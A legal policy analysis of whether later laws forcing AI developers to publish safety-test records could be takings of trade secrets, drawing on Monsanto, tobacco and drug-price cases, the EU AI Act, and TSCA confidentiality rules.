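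So a private firm that the developer pays will see more than the Illinois attorney general does. The unredacted report is the kind of evidence later legislators would want, but it remains retained data because the developer has not submitted it to the government. For the takings question, this makes the developer's position different from that of Monsanto, which submitted data after 1978 knowing that the government might publish it.

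Illinois exempts from freedom of information requests any unredacted audit report held by its emergency management agency or attorney general, and the auditor's notes and working papers. The audit provisions give officials no right to demand these documents, but the exemption protects copies that reach the government some other way, perhaps in a lawsuit.

Illinois's rules require a developer to keep an unredacted copy of the audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, and for five years after that. This improves on California's flat five years because the report will still exist after the model is retired. The Illinois rules don't address later publication, so a developer would have no promise that the report will stay confidential and no warning that it might be published.

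The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that the federal government had not challenged the California and New York laws, but thought Illinois's law might be more open to a challenge because it requires audits.

### The European Union's explicit promise

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 protects confidentiality more firmly than anything in the American state laws. It requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. They must protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code, among other interests. The provisions on general-purpose models apply Article 78 to the documentation that developers hand over, including their test results.

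If Congress had enacted this wording, a company that submitted a trade secret would have an argument close to Monsanto's for the data it submitted from 1972 to 1978. The article has an exception for cases covered by Article 5 of the 2016 trade secrets directive, such as revealing wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. This exception helps a whistleblower more than it would help an agency that wanted to publish every developer's test results.

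The consequences are different in Europe because companies there have no close equivalent to a Tucker Act claim. Article 78's main effect is likely to be on requests for documents. The General Court rejected a general presumption of confidentiality for drug trial reports partly because EU drug law did not restrict access to the file. An AI developer could cite Article 78 as such a restriction. It could also argue that the drug agency had finished assessing Translarna, the drug in that case, a year before the request, while the Commission's AI Office supervises a model for as long as it is on the market, so the model's file stays open throughout that time.

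That argument might persuade a court to presume that some documents in the file are confidential, but it should not cover all of them. Article 78 operates within the rest of EU law, including the access regulation, and it protects trade secrets and business information, not safety findings as such. A competitor could make little use of the bare conclusion that a model gives dangerous help with chemical weapons. But the article also protects public security, which might be a reason to withhold the details.

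Article 78 also lets authorities request only data that are strictly necessary and requires them to delete the data once they no longer need them. These limits could prove more lasting than the article's promise of confidentiality. The EPA could open decades of pesticide studies to the public in 1978 because it had kept them. European authorities that follow these rules would have much less to open.

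The main text on what developers publish is the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. The code is voluntary, but a developer can use it to show that it complies with the act. Developers that sign the safety chapter give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each covered model. They also publish summaries of these documents where that is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, the act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. They may leave out "sensitive commercial information" and passages whose publication would weaken their safeguards.

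That last category is wider than trade secrets, since a company does not have to show that the information is valuable because rivals lack it. But a permission in a voluntary code is easier to withdraw than one in a statute, and under the act, the AI Office is expected to encourage revisions of the code as standards develop. Developers that follow the code keep their model documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market, twice as long as California requires for redacted text.

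### Federal testing under terms nobody can read

The US federal government has access to models that no state official sees before release. Its testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The announcement described joint research on testing and safety but included no confidentiality terms.

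A company that shared test results without a written assurance would have the general protections of Exemption 4, which can rest on an implied assurance, and the Trade Secrets Act, which the Supreme Court refused to treat as a guarantee. One form of written assurance is a cooperative research and development agreement, a type of contract that federal laboratories use with companies. Under such an agreement, a statute forbids the agency to disclose the company's trade secrets, and the agency may also keep jointly developed results confidential for up to five years. That time limit is unusual among confidentiality rules, and it would make it hard for a company to say that it expected those results to stay secret forever.

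The government could pay more for breaking a promise in a binding contract than for breaking one in a statute. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable to savings institutions after Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised them by contract. A company with a similar promise about its test results could sue for breach without having to prove a taking. Many memoranda of understanding are not binding contracts, though, so the company's claim would depend heavily on the agreement's wording.

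Federal agreements can also weaken the state laws. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a federal testing agreement forbade a company to reveal the government's findings, the company could argue that the agreement overrode California's publication duty. Neither New York's final text nor the federal government's public statements make clear how often this could happen.

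The June 2026 executive order added a second route by calling for a voluntary framework under which the government gets access to the most capable models up to thirty days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that the practice looks like one. About ten days into June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If market access depends on taking part, the exchange resembles the one in *Monsanto* more than the word "voluntary" suggests.

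CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the government finished the framework around the beginning of August and has not published it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records on August 7 and then sued. Allen (2026) presents the organization's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The complaint alleges a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

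The suit first produced 132 pages in September. The AI commentator Gary Marcus, who saw them, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms on which AI companies join a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the identity of the government's "trusted partners", and the legal authority for the arrangement. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

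Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the records. The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. The government withheld it under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5, which cover classified national security information, information that another statute keeps secret, and privileged communications within the government. It did not cite Exemption 4, which covers companies' trade secrets, for the framework. The government is therefore protecting its own secrets, and the refusal is not evidence that companies received an assurance of confidentiality.

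Exemption 5 covers communications within or between agencies, so it is a surprising choice if officials have given the framework to the participating companies. The terms of a program that outsiders have joined are hard to describe as internal communications. The other two exemptions don't have this problem.

Because the framework is secret, its place in the *Monsanto* scheme is unknown. If its seven pages guarantee that the government will never publish what it learns, every participating company has had an explicit assurance since August. If they warn that results may become public, the companies couldn't claim that disclosure surprised them. The framework may also not address the question. Members of Congress writing a disclosure law would need to know which of these is true to estimate what the law might cost, and so far the public record doesn't show it.

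### Private contracts with evaluators

Private contracts give outsiders some of their most detailed access to AI developers. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, as it did with the assessment of its own research speed-up. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

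OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

Bank examinations differ from those of AI developers in who controls the confidential information. Federal banking regulators treat their examination reports as government property, and a bank may not publish its own report without permission. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer holds the right to redact. A future government that took over this kind of examination could adopt the banking rule and own the findings from the start. The developer would then have a claim only to its own secrets that the findings revealed.

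These contracts don't bind legislatures, so a company and its evaluator can't exempt themselves from a statute by agreeing to keep a document secret. The Constitution restricts state laws that impair contracts, but courts usually uphold such laws when they reasonably serve a significant public purpose. The contracts do preserve trade secrets, so a developer that shows its logs to METR under a duty of confidentiality can still make the retained-data argument from the tobacco case.

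The contracts also create a record of what developers normally keep private, which could matter for Exemption 4. Since *Argus Leader*, information a company gives a federal agency can be confidential only if the company customarily keeps it private. A developer that lets METR publish whole assessments with a few passages removed will have trouble claiming that it customarily keeps such assessments private, though it could still claim this for the removed passages. The difference between Anthropic's "narrow" redactions and OpenAI's broader right to remove confidential information matters for the same reason. If OpenAI used its right often, a wider range of its material would be customarily private.

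Custom matters less in a takings case, since *Monsanto* required an express assurance and Torruella relied on statutes and court decisions. An industry's standard contract is none of these. It could still influence legislators, who often start from what companies already do. According to SB 53, large developers had made publishing frameworks an industry best practice before the law required it.

More contracts of this kind are coming soon. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until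 January 31, so when the companies negotiate what their auditors may reveal, those standards will not yet exist.

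## What a stronger disclosure law would face

Legislators will learn how much these promises and permissions matter only when they require more disclosure. Suppose Congress passes such a law, effective January 1, 2028. It requires every large frontier developer to publish the full record of each evaluation it has run for catastrophic risk, including its methods, no matter when it ran the test. Federal agencies must release the copies in their files. California passes a matching law for the reports that its own offices hold. Both laws let officials withhold technical detail that would help someone build a weapon, but neither exempts trade secrets or offers payment.

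One developer has four kinds of record that these laws cover. In 2026 it gave test results to a federal tester under a confidentiality agreement, sent California a summary of the risks from models it was using internally, and published a report with its method for drawing out a model's full ability redacted. The fourth kind comes from its tests of new models after January 2028. No court has decided a case about records like these, so the odds below are rough judgments based on the older decisions.

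| Record | Chance that publishing it is a taking | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Results given to the federal tester | About 60 percent for methods and logs, under 10 percent for scores | The wording of the agreement |
| Summary sent to California | Under 10 percent | It probably contains no trade secret |
| Method redacted from the public report | About 40 percent | The developer never gave it to any government |
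| Results from after January 2028 | About 5 percent | The developer knew the rule before it ran the tests |

### Why the odds differ

The results in the federal tester's files most resemble the studies Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978. The U.S. Supreme Court found a reasonable expectation of confidentiality where Congress had promised pesticide makers in general that it would protect their information. In a signed agreement like this one, the government makes that promise to a particular company, at least as explicitly.

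The wording of the agency's promise could still defeat or weaken the developer's claim. If the agency promised secrecy only "to the extent permitted by law", the government would argue that the 2028 law changed what was permitted. If the agreement protected the results for five years, the developer would have lost only the last three years of protection. If the parties had only an informal understanding, the developer would have to rely on the Trade Secrets Act, which only Justice O'Connor thought was enough in *Monsanto*. A court might also treat the broken promise as a breach of contract, as in *Winstar*, and award money without deciding the Takings Clause question.

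California's assurance is also fairly strong, but the summary contains little to protect, because the developer writes it and can state conclusions without explaining methods. The summary might reveal an ability that the developer had not announced in 2026, but by 2028 the developer would probably have released the model with that ability, or a better one.

The outcome for the redacted method is the hardest of the four to predict. No official promised anything about it, which would defeat a claim over submitted data. But the tobacco case suggests that a company needs no promise to have a claim over a secret it has kept to itself, and this method is probably the most valuable trade secret of the four. The government's best reply would be that the developer should have expected more disclosure laws, because legislators were already writing them in its field.

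Musser points to two further defenses. The government can sometimes take property in an emergency without paying, and states have traditionally had more freedom to restrict property when they are protecting public health. Musser thinks both arguably extend to rules requiring frontier developers to share information about safety testing, though no court has said so. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons is plainly about public health, but the government would have more trouble explaining why the public needs the test's method as well as its result.

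Which court hears the claim also matters. A developer seeking substantial compensation from the United States has to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, and appeals go to the Federal Circuit. Neither court has to follow the First Circuit on tobacco or the Ninth Circuit on drug prices. In 2024 the Court of Federal Claims let part of Vanda's claim over its drug data go forward, so it is at least open to such cases.

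Test results from after January 2028 resemble the data Monsanto submitted after 1978, because a developer that runs a test in 2029 knows it will have to publish the outcome. The developer's best argument is that, unlike a pesticide maker, it gets no license in return, but the Supreme Court's raisin decision distinguished hazardous products from ordinary ones.

The low odds for new results have one exception. If the developer is still using its 2026 method in 2029, publishing the new test in full would reveal the old secret. The developer would then argue that it expected secrecy before the law existed, and a court would face the same difficult question as with the redacted report.

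### Money from the federal government

If the developer is right about any of the records covered by the federal law, it can normally get compensation but can't stop publication. The 2028 law, like the 1978 pesticide act, doesn't provide for or rule out payment for publication, so under *Monsanto* the developer can still sue under the Tucker Act, which rules out an injunction.

Congress could also require developers to go through arbitration before suing the government. The pesticide act sent companies to arbitration over reliance on their data, and the Court read it as requiring that step before a suit. Musser recommends a similar procedure for AI developers. It would make a court less likely to strike down the whole law or second-guess the price the arbitrator set.

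The history of takings law shows why a route to payment matters. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) explains that for most of the nineteenth century, owners usually could not sue for the value of property the government had taken. Judges could only order the government to give the property back. A Massachusetts court said in 1823 that if a law took land without providing payment, the only way to protect the owner would be "to declare void the public appropriation". State courts began to allow suits for money in the 1870s and then stopped granting injunctions. In 1887, Congress passed the Tucker Act, which let owners seek compensation from the federal government.

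Unlike land, a trade secret can't be returned to its owner once thousands of people have read it. A judge who doubts that the owner will ever be compensated therefore has a strong reason to block publication in advance. This makes a law that provides no way to compensate owners more vulnerable to an injunction when it takes trade secrets than when it takes land.

Justice Clarence Thomas would go further. In a separate opinion in *Knick*, he called it "untenable" for the government to take property and leave the owner to sue for compensation. He considers a taking invalid unless the government pays before or at the time. If a regulatory program can't work on those terms, he wrote, "so be it". No other justice joined that opinion, but under his rule the 2028 law would be at serious risk of being struck down.

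### Suing a state after *Knick*

*Knick* arose after a Pennsylvania township ordered owners in 2012 to open all cemeteries to the public during the day, including a small family plot on Rose Mary Knick's ninety-acre farm. A federal court dismissed her takings claim because a 1985 precedent required owners to seek compensation in state court first. But owners who lost in state court generally could not get a federal hearing afterward, because federal courts had to accept the state court's decision.

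The Supreme Court overruled the 1985 decision by five votes to four. It held that a government violates the Constitution as soon as it takes property without paying, and that the owner can go straight to federal court. The Court traced part of the earlier mistake to a misreading of *Monsanto*. Congress may make owners use an administrative procedure first, but a state can't impose that requirement on a federal constitutional claim. California could therefore offer developers an arbitration panel, but it probably couldn't require them to finish arbitration before suing in federal court.

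Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that as long as an owner can get compensation later, "governments need not fear that courts will enjoin their activities". This reassurance applies to disclosure laws too, provided that compensation really is available.

That is less certain for states than for the federal government. Knick sued a township under Section 1983, the federal civil rights law that lets people sue a "person" who violates their rights under state authority. A township counts as a person, but a state does not. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *DeVillier v. Texas* (2024), more than 120 property owners sued after their land flooded. Texas had built a barrier along a highway to keep one side dry during storms. The state argued that the owners could not sue it directly under the Takings Clause.

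The Court declined to decide the question because Texas lets owners sue for the value of property the government has taken, a procedure called inverse condemnation. At oral argument the state agreed that the owners could use it for their federal claims, and the justices unanimously sent the case back so they could do so. Every state except Ohio has a comparable action, and in Ohio an owner can ask a court to order the government to begin condemnation.

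The developer would therefore probably have to bring a claim over its California summary under the state's inverse condemnation law. States developed these claims mainly for land, and how well they work for trade secrets is unsettled. If California's courts refused to hear the claim, the developer could argue in federal court that it had no way to be compensated and seek an injunction against the state official responsible for publishing. Companies already name officials in such suits, as xAI did when it sued California's attorney general. California's lawyers would then have reason to argue that the state can be sued for money, because that is their best defense against an injunction.

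A federal court could also declare that a state violates the Constitution each time it publishes a trade secret without paying, as the trial judge did in the Oregon drug-price case. *Knick* makes that declaration easier to justify, because the violation no longer depends on what happens later in state court. A declaration doesn't by itself stop a state agency from publishing, but few agencies would ignore one.

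### What an old secret is worth

Neither government would owe the developer the cost of its tests. According to *Knick*, an owner generally receives the property's full value when the government took it, plus interest from that date. Under *Monsanto*, only the loss of competitive advantage counts, so the amount owed in January 2028 would depend on how much rivals gained by reading these records on that day.

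Most test results on a 2026 model, such as logs of how it behaved, would probably be of very little use to a competitor by January 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks which language model has the highest overall score across more than fifty benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models took the lead after it, up to June 2026, and held it for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, about fifteen newer models would take the lead between January 2026 and January 2028. Epoch AI counts even tiny differences in score as a change of leader, so leads would look somewhat longer under a stricter rule.

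Methods keep their value longer than results because a developer can use the same method on one model after another. The best measure of a method's value is probably the head start that publication gives rivals. If they would have worked out the same technique in three months, the developer loses three months of advantage. The pesticide arbitrators took this approach when they priced PPG's five-year head start at about $14 million. They could work from sales of known products, but there is no obvious way to separate the profit due to one testing technique from the profit due to everything else in an AI model.

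A court would also have to consider what competitors could learn without the publication. Musser describes how a company can train a small model on a larger one's answers and reproduce much of its behavior for far less money. The developer would argue that this makes it more important to protect what rivals can't extract this way. The government would argue that the developer was already losing its advantage. Both could be right about different secrets, which would leave much for expert witnesses to dispute.

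Requiring disclosure of past records would probably cost little, because old results should be cheap and even a good method should lose value every month. But the maximum cost for a method still in use is hard to estimate, since a short lead in this market can be worth a lot of money.

### How soon new results outnumber old ones

A developer's strongest claims concern records from before the 2028 law, so it matters how long those records would remain the larger share of its total. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in the first months of 2026, down from about 170 days in 2023.

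Suppose that the developer produces one equal-sized set of evaluation results for each release, that releases stay 49 days apart, and that protection begins on January 1, 2026, when SB 53 took effect. If the new law took effect two years later, about 15 sets would already be protected. Unprotected sets would first outnumber protected ones when the sixteenth arrived 784 days later, in late February 2030. If releases came twice as fast under the new law, this would happen in January 2029. If the gap between releases went back to 170 days, it would take until the middle of 2035.

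If releases come at a steady pace, new records take about as long to outnumber the old ones as the old ones took to build up, whether releases are seven weeks or seven months apart. The date of the law therefore matters more than the release interval. If legislators wait until 2036, they will face ten years of records made under the early rules, and new records will need about another ten years to match them in number.

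Counting sets probably overstates the problem, though. Someone deciding whether to trust the newest model mostly needs the results for that model, and the first unprotected set would arrive about seven weeks after the law took effect. The old records matter more to anyone checking whether safeguards have improved or worsened, or whether a company ignored an early warning.

### Compelled speech

A developer's First Amendment claim would be strongest against a duty to publish new results, where its takings claim is weakest. Such a duty makes the developer address the public in its own name, and a company can object to that even if the results contain no secrets. The developer would have a hard time calling it compelled speech when an agency releases its own files, because the agency is the one speaking. If a court finds that a law compels speech unconstitutionally, it normally blocks the law,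 so compensating the developer would not solve the problem.

The decision in the Oregon drug-price case would help the government, because the 2028 law requires only test records, not the developer's opinion of its own danger to society. Part of the Appeal, a newsletter on appellate law, notes that the Ninth Circuit did not fully clarify which standard applies to reporting rules that escape strict scrutiny.

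The Supreme Court could change this. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026), the drug industry also asks in its petition whether a state satisfies the First Amendment whenever its reporting rule aims to correct "information asymmetries" about a product. PhRMA objects that the Ninth Circuit treated that aim as enough by itself to uphold the Oregon law. This affects AI safety rules directly, because the usual argument for them is that developers know far more about their models than anyone else.

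A developer challenging the 2028 law would also cite the trial judge's remark in the xAI case that the company might win its free speech claim after a fuller hearing. The chance that a court would block some part of the duty to publish is perhaps one in three, much higher than the chance that a takings claim would stop publication, at least while the developer can sue for compensation.

### Preemption and the Roundup decision

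Unlike a law made by Congress, a state law could also be preempted, meaning that federal law overrides it where the two conflict or where Congress says so. The Supreme Court applied this rule in June 2026 to the pesticide statute at issue in *Monsanto*.

John Durnell, a Missouri man who had used the weedkiller Roundup for decades, developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. He sued Monsanto for failing to warn him, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million in 2023. The label carried no cancer warning because the EPA had approved it without one. The "Uniformity" section of the federal pesticide act, as quoted by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones.

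In *Monsanto v. Durnell*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ruled seven to two for the company, relying partly on an earlier case about a medical device law with nearly identical wording. According to News From The States, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that federal law required Monsanto to sell Roundup with the label the EPA had approved, so a state could not require an additional warning. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented. She thought the majority had put national uniformity ahead of consumer protection.

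Two features of the decision matter for AI. The Court relied on an express clause that Congress wrote. According to the law firm Dechert, the Court also treated the EPA's approval of one label as a federal "requirement". Dechert expects the reasoning to extend to over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods, because the statutes governing them have similar clauses.

If Congress passed an AI law with a uniformity clause, a federal official's approval of a developer's safety report could prevent California from requiring a fuller one. The developer would not need to prove a trade secret, an expectation or a loss. The state would not owe it any money, but the state's law would no longer apply. The pesticide act shows that Congress can open safety studies to the public and still stop states from adding their own warnings, so a federal disclosure law could make more information public while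 preventing states from requiring more.

The federal government's moves against state AI laws have fallen well short of this. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can direct federal lawyers, but it can't override a state statute without authority from Congress. Wilson Sonsini noted that the federal government had not challenged the California or New York laws by the summer of 2026, and Musser wrote in June that substantive federal regulation seemed to have stalled.

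The federal testing framework doesn't help a developer much here either. The June 2026 order describes it as voluntary, so it is hard to argue that the framework imposes a requirement that state law contradicts. That could change if the government began formally approving models for release, or if Congress turned the framework into a statute.

### Agency habit and the largest obstacle

A disclosure law also depends on the officials who carry it out. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency both kept trial data closed for years, and neither did so because of a takings ruling. The 2028 law would be less vulnerable to this problem because it requires publication instead of only permitting it. But officials would still have to read the old files and remove dangerous technical detail, and an office as new as New York's has few people to do it. If legislators don't fund that work, the files could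 stay closed for years even if no court blocks the law.

Compelled speech looks like the largest obstacle for the law as a whole. A compelled-speech claim can cover new results, which matter most to the public and for which the takings cases give companies almost no protection. If the claim succeeds, the court issues an injunction, and the government cannot pay compensation and continue requiring disclosure. The issue is also still being litigated, with the xAI appeal before the Ninth Circuit and the drug industry's petition before the Supreme Court.

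Preemption would be an even larger obstacle for a state law if Congress enacted a uniformity clause, but Congress has not voted on one. Agency habit has probably kept more safety data from the public than either doctrine, and legislators can do more about it by setting deadlines and paying for staff. The takings claim is the smallest obstacle for most of these records. It could be expensive for a few methods that developers still use, but its value falls as those methods age.

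### Whether a weak claim can still deter a state

Someone who shares Hattingh's worry could accept all of this and reply that legislators have to decide before any final judgment, when they face a letter from a law firm, an estimate that nobody can put limits on and the prospect of several years of litigation. A state that has to balance its budget might drop the bill even if it would probably have won in court.

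Oregon's experience gives this reply some support. The state has been defending its drug-price law in court since 2019, and it has published none of the information that companies claimed as trade secrets. The lawsuit may have deterred it, but it could also have decided that the public interest didn't require publication. Europe's medicines agency held back trial data on other companies' drugs after its lawyers warned of more suits.

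Other states seem to have drawn a different lesson from Oregon. More than 21 state attorneys general filed a brief supporting Oregon's law, according to Pharmaceutical Online (2025). The threat of a takings suit did not stop California's legislature from passing AB 2013, which has no exemption for trade secrets, or its governor from signing it while the trial court's ruling against Oregon still stood. California then defended the law against xAI and kept it in force.

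The frontier safety laws that followed do let developers redact trade secrets, and it is hard to tell why. Legislators may have feared a takings claim or responded to lobbying. SB 53's author presented redaction as a way to protect intellectual property, which many legislators favor regardless of the Constitution. If fear of a takings claim leads legislators to change a draft, little evidence of that remains, so the number of disclosure laws that pass can't measure the effect.

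Legal advice can have the same effect less visibly. Musser urges regulators not to treat transparency as the answer to every AI problem and to consider performance standards that require no disclosure. Musser has reasons besides the Takings Clause, and notes that companies might prefer clear numerical limits. But a legislator who reads this advice together with a warning about litigation could reasonably conclude that disclosure is the riskier choice.

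Even a weak threat of a takings claim would most likely lead to a narrower law. A cautious state would still require developers to publish new results, where the takings risk is small, but it would avoid most of the possible cost by exempting methods they had already redacted. Readers would then see scores without the information they need to judge the tests, which is the gap METR complained about in Anthropic's risk report.

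## Writing early rules that leave later disclosure open

Legislators can most easily reduce the risk of a later lawsuit when they write the first rule, before companies have relied on anything. American chemical law has tried several ways of doing this over fifty years, so it is a good guide to which ones work once companies file claims and an agency has to process them.

### Fifty years of the Toxic Substances Control Act

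Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976 to give the EPA power over industrial chemicals that laws on pesticides, food and drugs did not cover. Pesticide makers were then arguing with the agency about whether a safety study could be a trade secret. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond (2018), Congress had that dispute in mind when it wrote TSCA's section on confidentiality. The section protected trade secrets but not health and safety studies. Even for protected information, the U.S. Code (2005) required disclosure if the EPA's administrator found it necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. A chemical company that submitted a toxicity study in 1977 therefore had warning that the study might be disclosed, which pesticide makers did not get until 1978.

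Companies claimed confidentiality anyway. EPA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, that about 95 percent of the notices companies filed for new chemicals had some information marked as confidential (*Chemical Regulation*, 2005). The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, summarized a report that found such claims on more than 20 percent of health and safety studies and more than a quarter of "substantial risk" notices, in which companies tell the EPA about evidence of serious harm.

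The EPA could have rejected the claims on safety studies, but Earthjustice (2012), an environmental law group, wrote that the agency had historically accepted them without review. The EPA began to change this practice for the substantial-risk notices in 2010. It told GAO that it lacked the resources to challenge large numbers of claims. GAO still could not tell how many claims were justified when it published a later report, also titled *Chemical Regulation*, in 2013.

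GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) suggested that Congress make it clear that companies can't claim health and safety data as confidential, require them to justify claims when they file, set time limits on claims and penalize false ones. Congress held hearings but took no further action until June 2016, when it required justification and set a ten-year limit.

Since then, the EPA has had to review every claim that hides the identity of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of most other claims. By April 2025 it had made final decisions in 10,693 cases, according to EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*. It approved every reviewed claim in 61 percent of them, denied every claim in 28 percent, and approved some claims and denied others in the rest. These rates may partly reflect how closely the agency reviews claims, or which ones it takes first, since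 by EDF's count 97.8 percent of an early batch of 667 decisions were approvals in whole or in part.

### Reserving the power to disclose

The simplest option is a sentence stating that the law makes no promise:

> Nothing in this act assures a developer that information it submits or redacts will stay confidential. Where public safety calls for disclosure, the state may later publish that information or require the developer to publish it, even if it is a trade secret.

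TSCA has had a reservation since 1976. Today's pesticide law is another useful model. Its promise of confidentiality in the U.S. Code is "subject to the limitations" in two later subsections, one of which opens safety data to the public, so a company can't rely on the promise without having notice of the exception.

In a later lawsuit, this wording would put submitted AI data in the same position as the studies Monsanto submitted after 1978, which had almost no protection. It would help less with data that companies keep to themselves, because Judge Selya thought a company with an undisclosed secret needed no promise of confidentiality. Under Judge Torruella's approach, however, a reservation adopted in an industry's first years would become part of the legal tradition that shapes the industry's expectations.

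A developer would object that a legislature can't cancel a constitutional right by announcing that it may violate that right. *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001) gives this objection some support, because the Supreme Court refused to hold that someone who acquires land after a restriction takes effect can never claim a taking. The state would answer that *Monsanto* treated advance notice as decisive for trade secrets. That answer is good for information a company submits in return for a benefit, but much less certain for a method the developer never submitted. Tying the reservation to public safety, as the sample does, would make it look more like Oregon's public-interest exception, which all three appeals judges accepted.

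A reservation also needs to define clearly what it covers. Companies and advocates have argued for years about whether a chemical's name is part of a safety study. Beveridge & Diamond argues that TSCA still protects confidential names, while EDF considers the name an integral part of the study and complained when the EPA let companies hide it in substantial-risk notices. An AI law that opens "evaluation results" to disclosure should specify whether the phrase includes test questions, methods of drawing out a model's full ability, and the name of the unreleased model.

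Even clear statutory wording may not be enough to secure disclosure. The current U.S. Code lists health and safety studies under the heading "Information not protected from disclosure". According to EDF's *The Trump EPA’s latest TSCA gift to the chemical industry is illegal*, the EPA nevertheless accepted a confidentiality claim over the safety studies for one chemical and offered only links to company summaries for most of them. A reserved power to disclose weakens a company's confidentiality claim even if the power is never used, but the public gets the information only if the agency uses it.

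### A public-interest limit on redactions

California, New York and Illinois let developers redact trade secrets however much the public might need to know them. Hattingh's proposal would change that immediately. In shortened form, the clause would read:

> A developer may not redact a trade secret if the public needs the information to understand a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them.

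The developer could still redact the passage on security grounds, and legislators could list items that always stay exempt, such as model weights. Hattingh would add a review in which the developer sends its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who compares them with the standard. If the attorney general disputed a redaction, the developer could defend it or suggest another way to inform the public, and would then publish a corrected version.

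Both parts have precedents. California's Public Resources Code excludes certain health and safety data from trade secrecy, and Pennsylvania's rules on storage tanks can require a company to disclose a trade secret that bears on public health. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals require companies to justify their secrecy claims and let members of the public petition to have those claims challenged.

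The review procedure might help the state in court more than the standard would. Developers would submit the unredacted text to a government office under a law that warned of possible publication, so the state would have reserved the power to disclose it. Officials would also decide on particular passages, which would answer xAI's complaint that under AB 2013 nobody considers case by case whether the public needs the information. And the state would have its own copy of text that a California developer may otherwise destroy after five years.

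But the clause could cause the lawsuit that legislators hoped to avoid. It would require developers to publish now some of the methods with the strongest claim to be trade secrets, and the tobacco companies won in that situation, before they had handed anything over. A legislature that only wants to keep its options open could reserve the power to require disclosure later and wait. Hattingh expects the clause to apply rarely, because developers decide what goes into these documents and how to frame it. That freedom makes the burden lighter, but it also lets a developer leave a method out from the start and have nothing to redact.

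The workload is probably manageable. A state would deal with perhaps a dozen large AI developers, each publishing a few long documents a year. The EPA, by contrast, has had to process thousands of chemical filings, and reviewing safety studies one by one nearly stopped pesticide registration in the 1970s. But the state would need staff who can tell a valuable testing method from an ordinary one, and few attorneys general have them.

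### Expiry dates

TSCA's ten-year limit suggests another clause:

> A redaction lapses two years after publication unless the developer shows that the passage is still a trade secret. This section gives no assurance of secrecy before that date.

The first confidentiality claims under TSCA reached their time limit on June 22, 2026. Under the process described in EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026), the agency gives a company at least 60 days' notice before a claim expires. A company that wants more time must ask at least 30 days before the expiration date and show why it still needs secrecy. The EPA can then extend the claim by up to ten years. If the company doesn't ask, the EPA may publish the information without further notice.

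In April EPA (2026) released its first list of expiring confidentiality claims, covering those due to expire by the end of July, and said it would update the list monthly. The list included some substantial-risk notices, according to the law firm Wiley's *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire*. Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* reported that expiration would affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027. Companies worried about the paperwork and about notices going to employees who had left. Claims had begun to expire by late June, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). No count of the extensions granted or the information released appears to be available, so it is too early to say how much information the time limit has made public.

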